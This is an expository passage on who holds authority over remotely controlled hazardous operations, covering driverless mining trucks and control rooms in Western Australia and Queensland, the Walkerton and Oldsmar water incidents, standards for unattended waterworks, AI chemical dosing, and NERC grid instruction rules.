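Two theories from the 1980s differ on where authority should lie. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that in some systems small failures combine in unexpected ways (complexity) and trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening (tight coupling). Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and instant obedience to a plan. Perrow thought that no organisation could do both well, so serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, and that society should abandon the most dangerous ones, including nuclear power.

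Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to escape this dilemma. They found that US Navy aircraft carriers used a strict hierarchy for routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. These high-reliability organisations switched between central and local control, which Perrow had thought impossible.

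Calling these accidents inevitable understates the companies' responsibility. Perrow's dilemma fits the Deepwater Horizon's bridge well, since the crew had minutes to make an irreversible decision with poor information. It fits Texas City and Richmond poorly, because both crews had hours and the failures were ordinary ones, a bad gauge and a corroded pipe. The Nimrod's closely packed fuel pipes and hot ducts were the sort of complexity Perrow had in mind, but Haddon-Cave thought competent analysts would have found the danger.

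The high-reliability finding is a stronger argument for local authority, but not as strong as it first appears. It supports leaving the decision to the person who knows most, and that person may be somewhere else. Chevron's corrosion specialists probably knew more about the Richmond pipe than the people standing under it, and an engineer in Houston with the right data and the right job might have recognised the trouble at Macondo. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations that failed lacked the same habits. Aircraft carriers have large crews that train constantly, whereas Texas City had one operator for three units. Queensland has since applied high-reliability ideas to its mines, and companies now run some of those mines from control rooms hundreds of kilometres away.

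## Mines run from a distance, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 the mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks at West Angelas, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. In 2010 it opened an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Staff there now supervise driverless trucks at several mines, along with the railway and ports that carry the ore. BHP and Fortescue, which also mine iron ore, built control centres in Perth too, and BHP has another in Brisbane for its Queensland coal mines.

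The trucks are under autonomous control, and the person watching over them may be off-site, but they are largely not learning controllers.

### How a driverless truck gets permission to move

A loaded haul truck can weigh more than 500 tonnes, and it can crush a car without much effect on its own speed. Systems from different suppliers vary in their details, but they work roughly like this:

1. Staff draw a digital map of the mine, with its roads, lanes, intersections, speed limits, and places to load and dump. The map also has a boundary, and the trucks may not drive themselves outside it.
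2. A central computer gives each truck a job and a route, and reserves the stretch of road immediately ahead of it. The truck may enter only that stretch, and no other driverless truck can reserve it at the same time.
3. The truck finds its position by satellite, follows the path and reports back by radio.
4. Crewed vehicles inside the boundary carry transmitters. The computer surrounds each one with a moving exclusion zone, and a screen in the cab shows the driver where nearby trucks are about to go.
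5. Radar and laser sensors on the truck look for anything that is not on the map, such as a fallen rock. If they detect an obstacle, the truck slows or stops.
6. People who enter the area carry a stop device. Pressing its button halts the driverless trucks around them.
7. A controller watches the whole fleet and deals with exceptions. If a truck stops for an obstacle, the controller may have to ask somebody at the mine to go and look.

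The stop device gives its holder the first of the five powers over machines that someone in another city supervises. It works well because a truck is usually safe once it has stopped, whereas stopping a refinery unit or a waterworks can create new dangers. Driverless haulage is therefore one of the easier hazardous jobs to automate, and its record is weak evidence of how the same arrangement would perform in a refinery.

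Most of the protection comes from keeping people and trucks apart. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, then the state's mining regulator, recommends controlled entry points, signs, perimeter protection and, if possible, separate roads for light vehicles. If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down to a safe condition. Even rescuers need permission to enter. Someone from the autonomous mining team should brief them first and may have to escort them to the casualty, which could make a rescue slower than at a crewed mine.

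### A water cart in the assigned path

An accident before the code appeared shows how these layers can fail together. A driverless truck travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour collided with a crewed water cart in the truck's assigned path. According to an account quoted by PACE Today, the truck could not avoid the collision because of its speed and response time. The truck was significantly damaged and the cart's driver had minor injuries.

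Some arithmetic shows why obstacle detection is a weak last defence. Forty kilometres an hour is about 11 metres a second. Suppose that the truck takes one second to respond and then loses 1.5 metres a second of speed every second. It needs this distance to stop:

11 + 11² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = about 51 metres

If a wet road halves the truck's braking, its stopping distance rises to about 92 metres. The braking figures are invented, but any truck this size needs a long clear road to stop, and a vehicle turning across its path at an intersection may appear much closer than that.

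The cart's driver could monitor the trucks' paths on a screen but did not know what this truck was about to do. According to the account, inadequate control over changes to how staff planned and assigned roads in the system was also to blame. Flixborough had a similar weakness, but at a driverless mine the change may be only to a line on a map. Anyone who can redraw that line, on site or elsewhere, holds the fourth power, to change operating limits.

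The 2015 code recommends approval before anyone changes the system's settings, a review and acceptance test afterwards, a log of changes, and security to prevent unauthorised ones. Nobody had written such rules before, so the people drafting them had unusual freedom. Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reported that the work took 18 months, and that the committee drafting an international standard met in Perth during that time, in September 2014.

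That standard, ISO 17757, came out in 2017, with a second edition in 2019. It covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, including their stop systems, positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection, communications and supervisory software. Because it deals mainly with machines and the systems that run them, a company can follow it and still have to decide whether the controller in Perth or the supervisor in the pit has the final say when they disagree.

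### Two collisions in 2019

In February 2019 one driverless truck ran into another at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in the Pilbara. Fortescue said the autonomous system had not failed. In March two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain. Neither accident injured anyone.

Supporters of automation can argue that these collisions might have injured someone if drivers had been aboard. Critics can argue that the trucks could have hit an occupied water cart or supervisor's car, and that the separation between driverless trucks is supposed to be the part of the system that depends least on human attention.

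Rain is particularly difficult for a distant controller to manage. A driver who feels the wheels begin to slide can slow down, but a controller in Perth needs a sensor to detect the slippery patch or a person at the mine to report it. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code that also covers crewed vehicles, makes supervisors responsible for ensuring that operators drive to the conditions. Somebody must also assess whether worsening weather requires traffic to stop. The code warns that watering roads to suppress dust can make them slippery, so a hazard can appear even on a dry day, a few minutes after a water cart has passed. It advises cart drivers to spray in patches and avoid soaking bends, slopes and junctions.

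### Are driverless trucks safer?

In January 2018 Rio Tinto announced that its driverless trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material, with no injuries attributable to them since 2008. The record is encouraging, but it comes from the company and omits the hours the trucks worked, so it can't be used to calculate an injury rate. Reports on individual collisions can't be used for this either. A fair comparison would need the hours driven by driverless and crewed trucks on similar roads, which companies have not generally published.

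The hours matter because deaths are rare even in crewed fleets. Suppose that crewed trucks are involved in one death every 10 million truck-hours, and that a mine has 50 driverless trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year. To show with 95% confidence that the driverless trucks are safer, the mine would need about 30 million truck-hours without a death:

30,000,000 ÷ (50 × 6,000) = 100 years

An industry with 1,000 such trucks could do it in five years by pooling its records. Regulators could plausibly answer this question, unlike the question of whether safety cases prevent disasters.

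Comparing injury rates for whole mines can mislead, because automation can raise the rate while reducing the number of injuries. In a hypothetical mine, staff work a million hours a year and suffer ten injuries. Truck drivers account for 300,000 of those hours but only two of the injuries, because sitting in a cab is safer than repairing machinery. If the company automates all the trucks and nothing else changes, eight injuries remain in 700,000 hours. Injuries have fallen by a fifth, but the rate has risen from 10 to 11.4 per million hours. A supplier of automation could accurately quote the fall in injuries, and an opponent could accurately quote the rise in the rate.

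Any improvement may come partly from tighter access and separated traffic, which a mine usually introduces at the same time as driverless trucks. A crewed mine could partly copy those measures. The main gain probably comes from removing people from the pit, where a collision could kill them, rather than from better driving.

### The case for one control room, and the case against

Safety is only one reason mines automate. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a crewed one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Driverless trucks need no meal breaks or shift changes, and staff who work in Perth can go home at night instead of flying to a camp in the desert. Fewer workers face heat, dust and the fatigue of driving the same road for twelve hours.

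Safety is also an argument for central control, because some dangers are visible only to someone who can see the whole operation. On the night of the Piper Alpha disaster, the managers of the Claymore and Tartan platforms could not tell how badly Piper Alpha was damaged. A controller who sees the mine, the railway and the port together should be able to stop one part when another is in trouble.

In November 2018, a BHP ore train with 268 wagons rolled away in the Pilbara after its driver climbed down to inspect it, and ran for 92 kilometres with nobody aboard. Staff at BHP's control centre in Perth switched a set of points to derail it, and nobody was injured. The driver had been closest to the danger, but once the train was moving, only the control centre could stop it.

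Mining unions in Australia have objected to automation and remote control partly because of job losses, especially in mining towns. They also argue that people still working around the trucks are put at risk because they depend on software and radio links they cannot check themselves, and because distant controllers may not understand conditions on the ground. Job losses have some bearing on safety too, since a mine with fewer people has fewer who might notice a cracked road edge or help in an emergency.

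Workers also had a limited part in drafting the 2015 code. The working group represented mine operators, equipment manufacturers and the regulator, and others could comment on a public draft. The code's advice to companies includes consulting their workers, but workers' limited part in the drafting may help to explain why much of the code concerns system design and little of it deals with disputes over who is in charge.

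### Western Australia regulates the trucks more closely than the control room

The 2015 code sets a demanding standard for the machines. An autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one could reasonably be expected to be, even if it loses communication with its main control system. This would make a good top-level claim in a safety case, but the evidence for it would be harder to find because comparable operating hours are scarce.

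The same code does not apply to remote operations centres, drones, simple remote control, or automation that runs on fixed infrastructure, such as trains. A company could therefore follow all its recommendations on trucks and still have no guidance on how many trucks one person in Perth should supervise.

The law around the code has since changed. Most of Western Australia's new safety legislation took effect on 31 March 2022, for mines as well as general industry, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New Western Australia work health safety WHS laws commence*. The code belongs to the older Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, and the regulator's page about it, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, dated February 2025, still describes its purpose in terms of that Act. The code's technical advice remains useful, but its legal weight is now less clear.

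The traffic code of August 2026 fills part of the gap. It is an approved code under the new law, so a court may use it as evidence of what is reasonably practicable. It states that companies now automate loaders, drills, light vehicles and road trains as well as haul trucks. Before introducing such equipment, a company must notify the regulator of a high-risk mining activity and show that its safety management system can accommodate the change. Offshore operators must similarly justify material changes in their safety cases.

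The state seems to regulate the control room itself mainly through general duties. A company must, so far as is reasonably practicable, protect people whom its work could endanger, including miners in the Pilbara whom its staff in Perth could harm. The mine must also have a site senior executive, who has control of the mine and should approve its traffic plan. WorkSafe WA's *Managing statutory positions on mine sites* explains that this person must be "at or near" the mine, so that somebody is available to manage it and deal with emergencies.

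WorkSafe WA sets no maximum distance or travelling time. An executive who sleeps at the mine's camp counts as being at the mine, and one who commutes daily from a nearby town counts as near it. The company must assess and document when an alternate has to take over. By any ordinary reading, an executive based in Perth would not be near a mine in the Pilbara. The Victorian requirement for a certificated manager at the mine survives here in a looser form, but the qualifications have become stricter again. Mining Magazine's *WorkSafe WA availability is the best ability* reported that people in the state's statutory mining positions had until 30 March 2026 to meet new criteria, which included an examination for almost all of them.

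Statutory supervisors rank below the executive. WorkSafe WA describes each of them as "the single person who manages the tasks of all workers" in an appointed part of the mine, along with the hazards and interactions there. That description suits a pit where people drive the trucks, but when a controller in Perth releases a driverless truck into the supervisor's area, two people manage interactions there, and the company has to decide how they share the job.

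Shift handovers raise the same problem. The traffic code requires an outgoing supervisor to give the next one a written report on the state of the mine and its equipment, and the incoming supervisor must pass it on to the workers under them. A controller in Perth may not be one of those workers, and so may not receive the report. Handovers can fail even when crews work at the same site, as on Piper Alpha, where one crew did not tell the next that a valve was missing.

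### Forty-seven deaths in Queensland

Queensland has gone further and amended its mining Acts to cover control rooms. The change came out of a review of the state's mine and quarry deaths, most of which had nothing to do with automation.

After a run of fatal accidents, the government commissioned the forensic engineer Sean Brady to examine all 47 such deaths between 2000 and 2019. Brady found that most came from a combination of ordinary failures, such as a missing or ineffective safeguard, a worker without training for the task, or a supervisor who was absent or did too little. Few were freak events. He described a "fatality cycle", in which several deaths prompt a burst of effort, the number falls, attention drifts and deaths rise again. He recommended that the industry adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, including constantly looking for small signs of trouble.

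Brady also thought that mines paid too much attention to lost-time injuries. This measure counts sprained ankles alongside near-disasters, and companies can improve their figures by giving injured people light work. In response, the government's 2024 bill ended the duty to track these injuries so that the regulator could concentrate on serious accidents and on incidents that could have caused them.

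The Queensland Government's *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) also use the review to justify keeping the site senior executive at or near the mine, though the link is rather loose. According to the notes, "as many as 47" deaths involved some mixture of poor training, failed safeguards and inadequate supervision. But 47 is the total number of deaths Brady examined, so the figure does not show which deaths involved inadequate supervision, let alone whether the most senior person was away. A missing supervisor at the workface may matter more than a missing executive. The requirement can still be sensible, because an executive who lives beside the mine has more chances to notice that its supervisors are absent.

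### What Queensland's law allows a remote centre to do

The Queensland Government's *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024) received assent on 18 June 2024 and amended both the Act for coal mines and the Act for other mines. The latter, the Queensland Government's *Mining and Quarrying Safety and Health Act 1999* (1999), still contained the new provisions on 1 July 2026, in much the same words as the explanatory notes. The transitional provisions of further amendments made in 2026 concern the chair of an advisory committee, not remote centres.

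The Act defines a remote operating centre as a facility off the mine that monitors operations there and also supplies information to the mine, operates its equipment remotely, or both. The centre may supply information that the site senior executive or other supervisors at the mine use to make decisions, as long as nobody at the centre makes those decisions or gives instructions. It may operate equipment under the direction of those same people and within the mine's safety and health management system.

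The mine must have a single safety system that covers the centre and any remote operation of equipment. Before people at the centre start such work, the site senior executive must make sure they know the relevant parts of the system, understand the mine's hazards and are competent. People at the centre must follow safety instructions from the site and pass on information that others need to protect themselves.

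| | Western Australia | Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| How does the law treat remote centres? | Mainly through general duties, since the 2015 code excludes them | It defines them and makes them part of the mine's safety system |
| Where must the site senior executive be? | At or near the mine, with no fixed distance | At or near the mine when performing the job's duties |
| What if the executive is away? | The company decides when an alternate is needed and documents its reasons | Up to 14 days for work or leave is allowed, and a longer absence requires a written acting appointment |
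| Can one executive cover several mines? | With the regulator's approval | Only in certain cases, such as some adjacent or very small mines |
| What must happen before a major change? | The company notifies the regulator of high-risk activities, including the introduction of autonomous equipment | The executive reviews changes to the safety system with workers or their representatives, and larger mines give an inspector two months' notice of significant changes to operations |

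The Act requires an acting executive only when the senior executive is absent for more than 14 days, so a mine could go two weeks with its senior executive far away and no formal substitute. Supervisors would still be at the mine, and its management plan must provide cover for them if they are absent.

The definition of a remote centre also has some odd results. A dispatcher in Brisbane who sends a driverless truck to a different dump could be operating equipment under the direction of the site, which the definition covers, but one who radios the same order to a human driver seems to be giving an instruction, which it does not cover. A centre that regularly gave orders to the mine would apparently fall outside the definition. Its staff would keep some duties, because the Act also binds people away from the mine who may affect safety there, but the training rule for remote staff might not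 apply to them. The definition describes the relationship Parliament wanted and is less clear about what follows when a company departs from it.

In Queensland, direction stays with the people at the mine, even when an engineer in Brisbane has better data. This also fits awkwardly with the high-reliability ideas that the government cited, which favour letting whoever knows most about the problem decide. The duty to share information should reduce this disadvantage, provided that somebody at the mine is free to listen.

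### Stopping a mine from Brisbane

If the risk at a Queensland mine becomes unacceptable, the Act requires people to evacuate to a safe place and allows action such as stopping equipment. It lists who may take that action: the company, the site senior executive, workers, their representatives and government inspectors. The list does not include staff at remote centres, and "worker" means someone who carries out work at a mine. Remote staff do have a duty to take any reasonable and necessary step to prevent unacceptable risk, so an operator in Brisbane who sees a truck heading for a person should surely stop it. But the Act could easily have named them, and an operator who spends a few seconds wondering whether the decision is theirs may act too late.

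The workers' representatives have a much clearer power. A trained site safety and health representative who reasonably believes that operations pose a serious danger must first consult the executive or a supervisor. If there is no time, or they cannot agree, the representative may stop all or part of the operation and send people to safety. Britain's Victorian miners could appoint inspectors but could not give them this power. The representative's power extends to operations controlled from another city, because it depends on the danger to workers at the mine.

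The executive is responsible for restarting, which must wait until the risk is acceptable. The Act sets the same maximum fine for an executive who allows a restart too soon as for a representative who unnecessarily impedes production, which may make some representatives cautious.

Only workers at the mine can elect or serve as these representatives. On a plain reading, this excludes remote-centre staff. As companies move jobs from the pit to the city, fewer people can vote for the representative who may stop the trucks, and those excluded include more of the people who understand the trucks' control system.

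## Water treatment without staff on site, 2000 to 2026

Many small waterworks already had nobody on site for most of the day when mining companies began building control rooms in distant cities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people, who could hardly pay for someone to watch the controls all night. PBS NewsHour's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* (2021) reports that treatment plants typically lack the computer security of nuclear plants and the power grid.

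Contaminated water may not make customers ill until days after it leaves the plant. Laboratory tests for bacteria take at least 24 hours, so people have often drunk the water before anyone knows the result. Cutting off the supply is also dangerous, so public health officials can tell people to boil the water instead. There is no real equivalent to this power in a mine or a refinery.

### Seven deaths in Walkerton

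In May 2000 officials used that power too late in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Judge Dennis O'Connor led the public inquiry, and his *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) traced the outbreak to Well 5, one of three that supplied the town. The well was shallow and drew on cracked rock, so after days of heavy rain, bacteria from cattle manure on a nearby farm could reach it quickly. The farmer had followed accepted practice.

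Stan Koebel, the general manager, and his brother Frank, the foreman, ran the waterworks. Their main safeguard was chlorine. Some of it is used up reacting with substances in the water, and the remainder, called the residual, keeps the water disinfected on its way to the tap. Ontario's guidelines called for a residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes. If the residual drops to zero, contamination is probably using up chlorine faster than the plant adds it.

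Frank Koebel visited Well 5 on 13 and 14 May, while bacteria were very likely entering the water supply. He did not measure the chlorine residual, and he wrote made-up figures in the log. Staff had done the same on most days for more than 20 years. They also added too little chlorine and mislabelled sampling locations. They thought the untreated water was safe and often drank it. Some residents had asked for less chlorine because they disliked the taste.

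On 15 May Stan Koebel learned that Well 7 was pumping water without a chlorinator, but he let it run until noon on 19 May. On 17 May a laboratory told him that samples of the town's water contained *E. coli*. He kept the results to himself, flushed the pipes and added extra chlorine. When the local health unit telephoned on 19 May to ask about sick children, he said he thought the water was "okay". He later had his brother alter the log for Well 7. O'Connor concluded that Koebel was trying to hide the missing chlorinator, which had not caused the outbreak, and that he did not know *E. coli* could kill.

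### Who could warn the town

According to *The Role of the Public Health Authorities*, a chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry's report, the local medical officer of health could advise people to boil their water. The medical officer or a public health inspector could also issue a legal order, which was better suited to restaurants and water suppliers. The law protected the medical officer from local politicians by requiring a two-thirds vote of the health board and the minister's consent for dismissal.

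This independence was of little use without accurate information. The health unit spoke to Stan Koebel twice on 19 May and twice on 20 May, and believed him. It issued its advisory at 1.30 p.m. on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory confirmed *E. coli* in a patient. If he had told the truth on 19 May, the advisory would have gone out that day and prevented at least 300 to 400 illnesses.

O'Connor did not blame the health unit for the delay. The symptoms suggested contaminated food, and the unit's staff knew of no *E. coli* outbreak from a treated water supply in North America. An unnecessary warning might also have made people less likely to obey the next one. But he thought staff should have told callers that the cause was still unknown, instead of assuring them that the water was safe.

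Other possible warnings also depended on Stan Koebel. The laboratory sent the results to him but not to the health unit or the environment ministry, which no regulation required it to notify. A waterworks employee, Robert McKay, called the ministry's emergency line anonymously on 20 May, but the ministry then called Koebel, who misled it too. Ontario has since required laboratories to report bad results directly to the authorities.

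O'Connor found that continuous chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the Walkerton outbreak. He assumed that they would have sounded an alarm and probably shut off the well automatically, because nobody was there around the clock and the town had other wells. The operators, the Koebels, did not have the training to see that the well needed monitors. The ministry had known since the 1970s that the well was vulnerable, and its objectives had included continuous monitoring of such wells since 1994, but it never checked whether existing wells complied. The Government of Ontario's *Part One Recommendations* lists O'Connor's proposal to make the monitors compulsory for vulnerable groundwater.

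### The overall responsible operator

Both brothers held Class 3 operator's licences, which they had received for experience, without taking a course or an examination. After the inquiry, the Ontario Ministry of the Environment gave everyone licensed in this way until May 2006 to pass an examination, or until May 2005 if they were in overall charge of a system.

Ontario calls the person in charge of a waterworks the overall responsible operator. The title dates from 2004, but a Government of Ontario notice on the parallel wastewater rules shows that a similar role existed before then. Under Ontario's regulation, the owner must designate someone whose certificate is at least as high as the class of the system. A deputy's certificate may be one class lower, but the owner may rely on deputies for no more than 150 days in any 12 months. The regulation bases authority on this qualification and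 does not require the operator to be in a particular place, whereas Queensland expects its senior mine executives to be at or near the mine.

The regulation also provides for an operator-in-charge, who may set the plant's operating parameters, such as the chlorine dose, or direct other operators to set them. Trainees cannot hold this post. Every log entry must identify the person who made it, which helps trace false entries but does not prevent them. The qualification has wide support in the industry. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025) backed mandatory certification for people in responsible charge of plants in a draft policy.

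### A safety case for a glass of water

The World Health Organization (WHO) began recommending water safety plans in 2004. The supplier studies the whole route from the source to the tap, asks what could go wrong at each stage, and decides how to control it and how to tell whether the control is working. A plan for Well 5 might have included this entry:

- **Hazard:** heavy rain washes bacteria from manure into the well.
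- **Control:** chlorine.
- **Limit:** a residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes.
- **Monitoring:** a continuous chlorine meter with an alarm.
- **Response:** shut the well, switch to Wells 6 and 7, and inform the health unit.
- **Verification:** regular laboratory tests for bacteria.

Like a safety case, a water safety plan applies to one place and links each danger to a safeguard and to evidence about that safeguard. It would have made someone ask about the cracked rock at Well 5. However, the plan is mainly a tool for managing the supply. The supplier does not usually have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether a regulator must approve the plan depends on the country. The WHO recommends independent surveillance alongside the plan.

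The false logs at Walkerton show why outside scrutiny matters, because they would have been part of the evidence for the chlorine control. O'Connor thought inspectors would have exposed the falsification if they had properly examined the daily sheets, but the ministry had not told them to do so.

### What a plant needs before its staff go home

Regulators from ten American states and Ontario jointly write a guide to the design of waterworks. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) includes a policy, first adopted in 1997, on unattended plants that treat water from rivers and lakes. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as the current one. The 2012 policy asked for these safeguards, among others:

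1. An engineering report, before anyone designs the automation, that identifies every critical function and the conditions that should shut the plant down.
2. Automatic shutdown on every major alarm, with no automatic restart afterwards. The control system may respond to minor alarms by adjusting the process.
3. A certified operator on standby at all times, who can run the plant remotely and reach it within a reasonable time.
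4. A visit by a certified operator at least once a day.
5. Weekly checks of communications and controls, and "challenge tests", in which staff deliberately create or simulate a fault to see whether the system responds.
6. A demonstration lasting at least six months, with a certified operator on duty. The final plan must deal with every problem and alarm that occurs.
7. Manual control of all equipment, and a backup battery for the control system.

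The policy comes close to requiring a safety case, because the owner has to explain how the plant could fail and show that the safeguards work. It does not require the person who restarts the plant after a major alarm to be on site, whereas the American offshore rule leaves the decision to restart to someone on the facility.

Automatic shutdown is practical only because the policy also requires enough stored water to keep the town supplied. Suppose that a town of 4,800 people uses 350 litres per person per day, or 70 cubic metres an hour. Its tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of treated water, of which 300 are reserved for firefighting. After a shutdown, the tank would last:

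(1,000 − 300) ÷ 70 = 10 hours

An operator who lives an hour away has time to drive in and find and repair the fault. With a tank a quarter of that size, the town would have to start using its firefighting reserve immediately.

Storage also gives chlorine time to work. Engineers multiply the residual by the contact time, so Ontario's old guideline gives 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. If the operator restarts the plant at twice the usual flow to refill an empty system, the contact time may halve, and the water will then need twice the residual to reach the same figure. A careless restart could therefore send out poorly disinfected water even after someone has fixed the original fault.

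The *Recommended Standards* are guidance, and each state decides how to use them. Some states outside the group borrow from them too. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Design Criteria for Potable Water Systems* (2022) took its structure and much of its content from the 2018 edition. State rules differ on how much a machine may do and how often a person must be present:

- **Illinois:** The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* accepts automatic shutdown if people carry out the restart. It allows automatic starting at plants that treat only groundwater in equipment not exposed to contamination.
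- **Wisconsin:** The State of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Administrative Code* calls for daily visits, standby operators, manual override of every function, and alarms for faults such as a chemical dose outside its range.
- **Florida:** The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Treatment Plant Classification And Staffing* makes suppliers keep licensed operators on site for set hours or visits.

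Looser rules for groundwater make sense because deep wells are usually cleaner than rivers, but they work only if each well is classified correctly. Ontario's inspectors wrongly treated Well 5 as a secure source in 1991, 1995 and 1998.

Owners have a financial reason to accept these conditions. WaterWorld's *Upgrades, Operational Enhancements Ready Plant for Remote Operations* describes how a plant at Haverhill prepared for remote operation with better monitoring, an alarm system that pages staff, new written procedures and training. Some of these changes would also help a fully staffed plant.

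### The lye at Oldsmar

According to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), an operator was on site at the Florida plant on the afternoon of 5 February 2021 when a remote user opened the controls for sodium hydroxide, or lye, and raised the dose. The operator immediately lowered it again. Waterworks use small amounts of lye to make water less acidic. Someone had also logged in that morning, but this had caused no concern because supervisors often did so.

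CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that a setting at the plant went from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. The sheriff said the public was never in danger, and officials pointed to other safeguards that would have prevented harm. For two years, American officials cited Oldsmar as a warning about hackers.

In 2023 the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, gave a different account, calling the incident a "non-event" in which an employee clicked the wrong buttons and the problem was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). The FBI said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), but told CyberScoop only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion.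 That does not prove that the employee was at fault, and the sheriff's office still described the case as open. But a slip is plausible, because somebody who typed 110 over 100 and left two old zeros behind would have entered 11,000, as an American information-sharing group for water utilities had suggested.

Oldsmar is good evidence for having someone at the controls if an outsider changed the dose, but weaker evidence if the operator corrected their own mistake. In both accounts, the control system accepted a setting 110 times the normal one. A fixed maximum could have blocked that setting, provided whoever entered it could not also change the maximum. A small dosing pump also limits how fast a chemical can enter the water, and a tank that holds about a day's supply limits the total.

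### AI chooses the dose

Fixed limits matter more when a learning controller makes the routine choices. One such choice is the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. The right dose changes with the water's temperature, acidity and cloudiness. Operators traditionally find it by testing several doses in jars of untreated water, but a learning controller can estimate it from sensor readings every few minutes. K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, uses AI to choose chemical doses at its Hwaseong plant and has extended the approach to other plants.

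Learning controllers can adjust aeration at wastewater plants. Bacteria need oxygen to break down the sewage, and the blowers that supply the air often use about half of a plant's electricity. A controller that predicts how much sewage is coming can slow the blowers when the bacteria need less air. Too little air may let ammonia pass into the river and kill fish. That is serious, but nobody drinks the water straight from the plant, so aeration is a safer place to try a learning controller than drinking-water treatment.

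K-water reports savings on chemicals and electricity, but these savings are little evidence of safety. A controller trained to save chemicals tends to work closer to the lowest safe dose, which leaves a smaller safety margin if a sensor is faulty or a storm arrives suddenly.

Suppose a plant normally adds 20 milligrams of coagulant per litre. Its engineers let the learning controller set the dose anywhere from 10 to 40, changing it by no more than 2 every ten minutes. The ordinary control system enforces these limits and returns to a fixed dose if the learning controller fails. The limits prevent a jump like the one at Oldsmar, but raising the dose from 20 to 40 takes 100 minutes, which may be too slow when a storm muddies the river.

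The limits also don't prevent a wrong dose that falls within the range. If dirt on a sensor makes muddy water look clear, the controller may set a dose of 12 when the water needs 30. A separate turbidity meter after the filters could detect the resulting cloudiness and shut the plant down, if the learning controller cannot change the meter's trip point. An operator can also override the dose, since both the 2012 policy and Wisconsin's rules require manual control. But the operator of an unattended plant may be asleep at home, and a dose within the permitted range sets off no alarm.

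Ontario's rules fit this arrangement awkwardly. The operator-in-charge has the power to set operating parameters and must make sure someone records every adjustment. A controller that revises the dose every ten minutes could make 144 adjustments a day. Software can easily record them, but the regulation places duties on people, so the operator-in-charge presumably remains answerable for all of them. In practice, the operator's main decision would be the range of 10 to 40.

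Approval becomes harder if the controller keeps learning after it enters service. In 2023 Martha White, Adam White and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported tests of learning systems that predicted sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant. A system that went on learning made better predictions than one whose training had stopped, because conditions at the plant kept changing. A frozen controller may therefore get worse, but one that keeps learning will soon differ from the one that passed the demonstration. A regulator could reasonably ask for new challenge tests whenever the controller changes. It could also reasonably ask for a full-year trial where the plant draws from a river, because a six-month trial from January to June would miss late-summer algae and autumn storms.

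## Power stations: off-site instructions and reactors without a control-room crew

Power stations followed off-site instructions long before mines or waterworks did. An electricity network stores very little of the power it carries, so generation has to match demand second by second, and nobody at a single station can see whether it does. Grid operators monitor the whole network and tell stations when to start, stop or change their output, often from hundreds of kilometres away.

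### Obey unless it is unsafe

In the United States and much of Canada, these orders come under standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* requires a power station's operator to follow operating instructions from the company that runs the local transmission system. The operator may refuse only if the station physically cannot comply, or if doing so would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

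NERC's *TOP-001-6*, a later version, also requires a station that refuses an instruction to tell the transmission company that it cannot comply, and to be able to show which requirement the instruction would have broken. A related standard, IRO-001-4, applies the same exception to instructions from reliability coordinators, who oversee wider regions. NERC graded every unjustified refusal under that standard as a severe violation.

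Suppose a transmission line fails and the grid operator tells a gas-fired station to raise its output from 300 to 340 megawatts. One of the turbine's bearings is already vibrating close to the manufacturer's limit. The station can refuse, because the limit is a written equipment requirement. A station operator who only thinks the bearing sounds wrong has less evidence to justify a refusal afterwards, and may hesitate.

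The grid operator therefore tells the station how much power to produce but does not take over responsibility for its safety. It can ask the station to start, but the station's staff decide whether the turbine is fit to do so. This division has worked for decades, though it depends on someone at the station, or responsible for it, knowing enough to refuse.

### Stations with nobody in them

Companies already run many hydroelectric, gas and battery plants from central control rooms. Hydro plants suit this well because they need no fuel deliveries, start within minutes and often stand in remote valleys. Some gas turbines run only when demand peaks, and batteries need nobody to adjust them from hour to hour. Technicians visit to inspect and repair the equipment. The grid operator sends its instructions to someone in the owner's control room, who has to judge from instruments whether they are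 safe to carry out.

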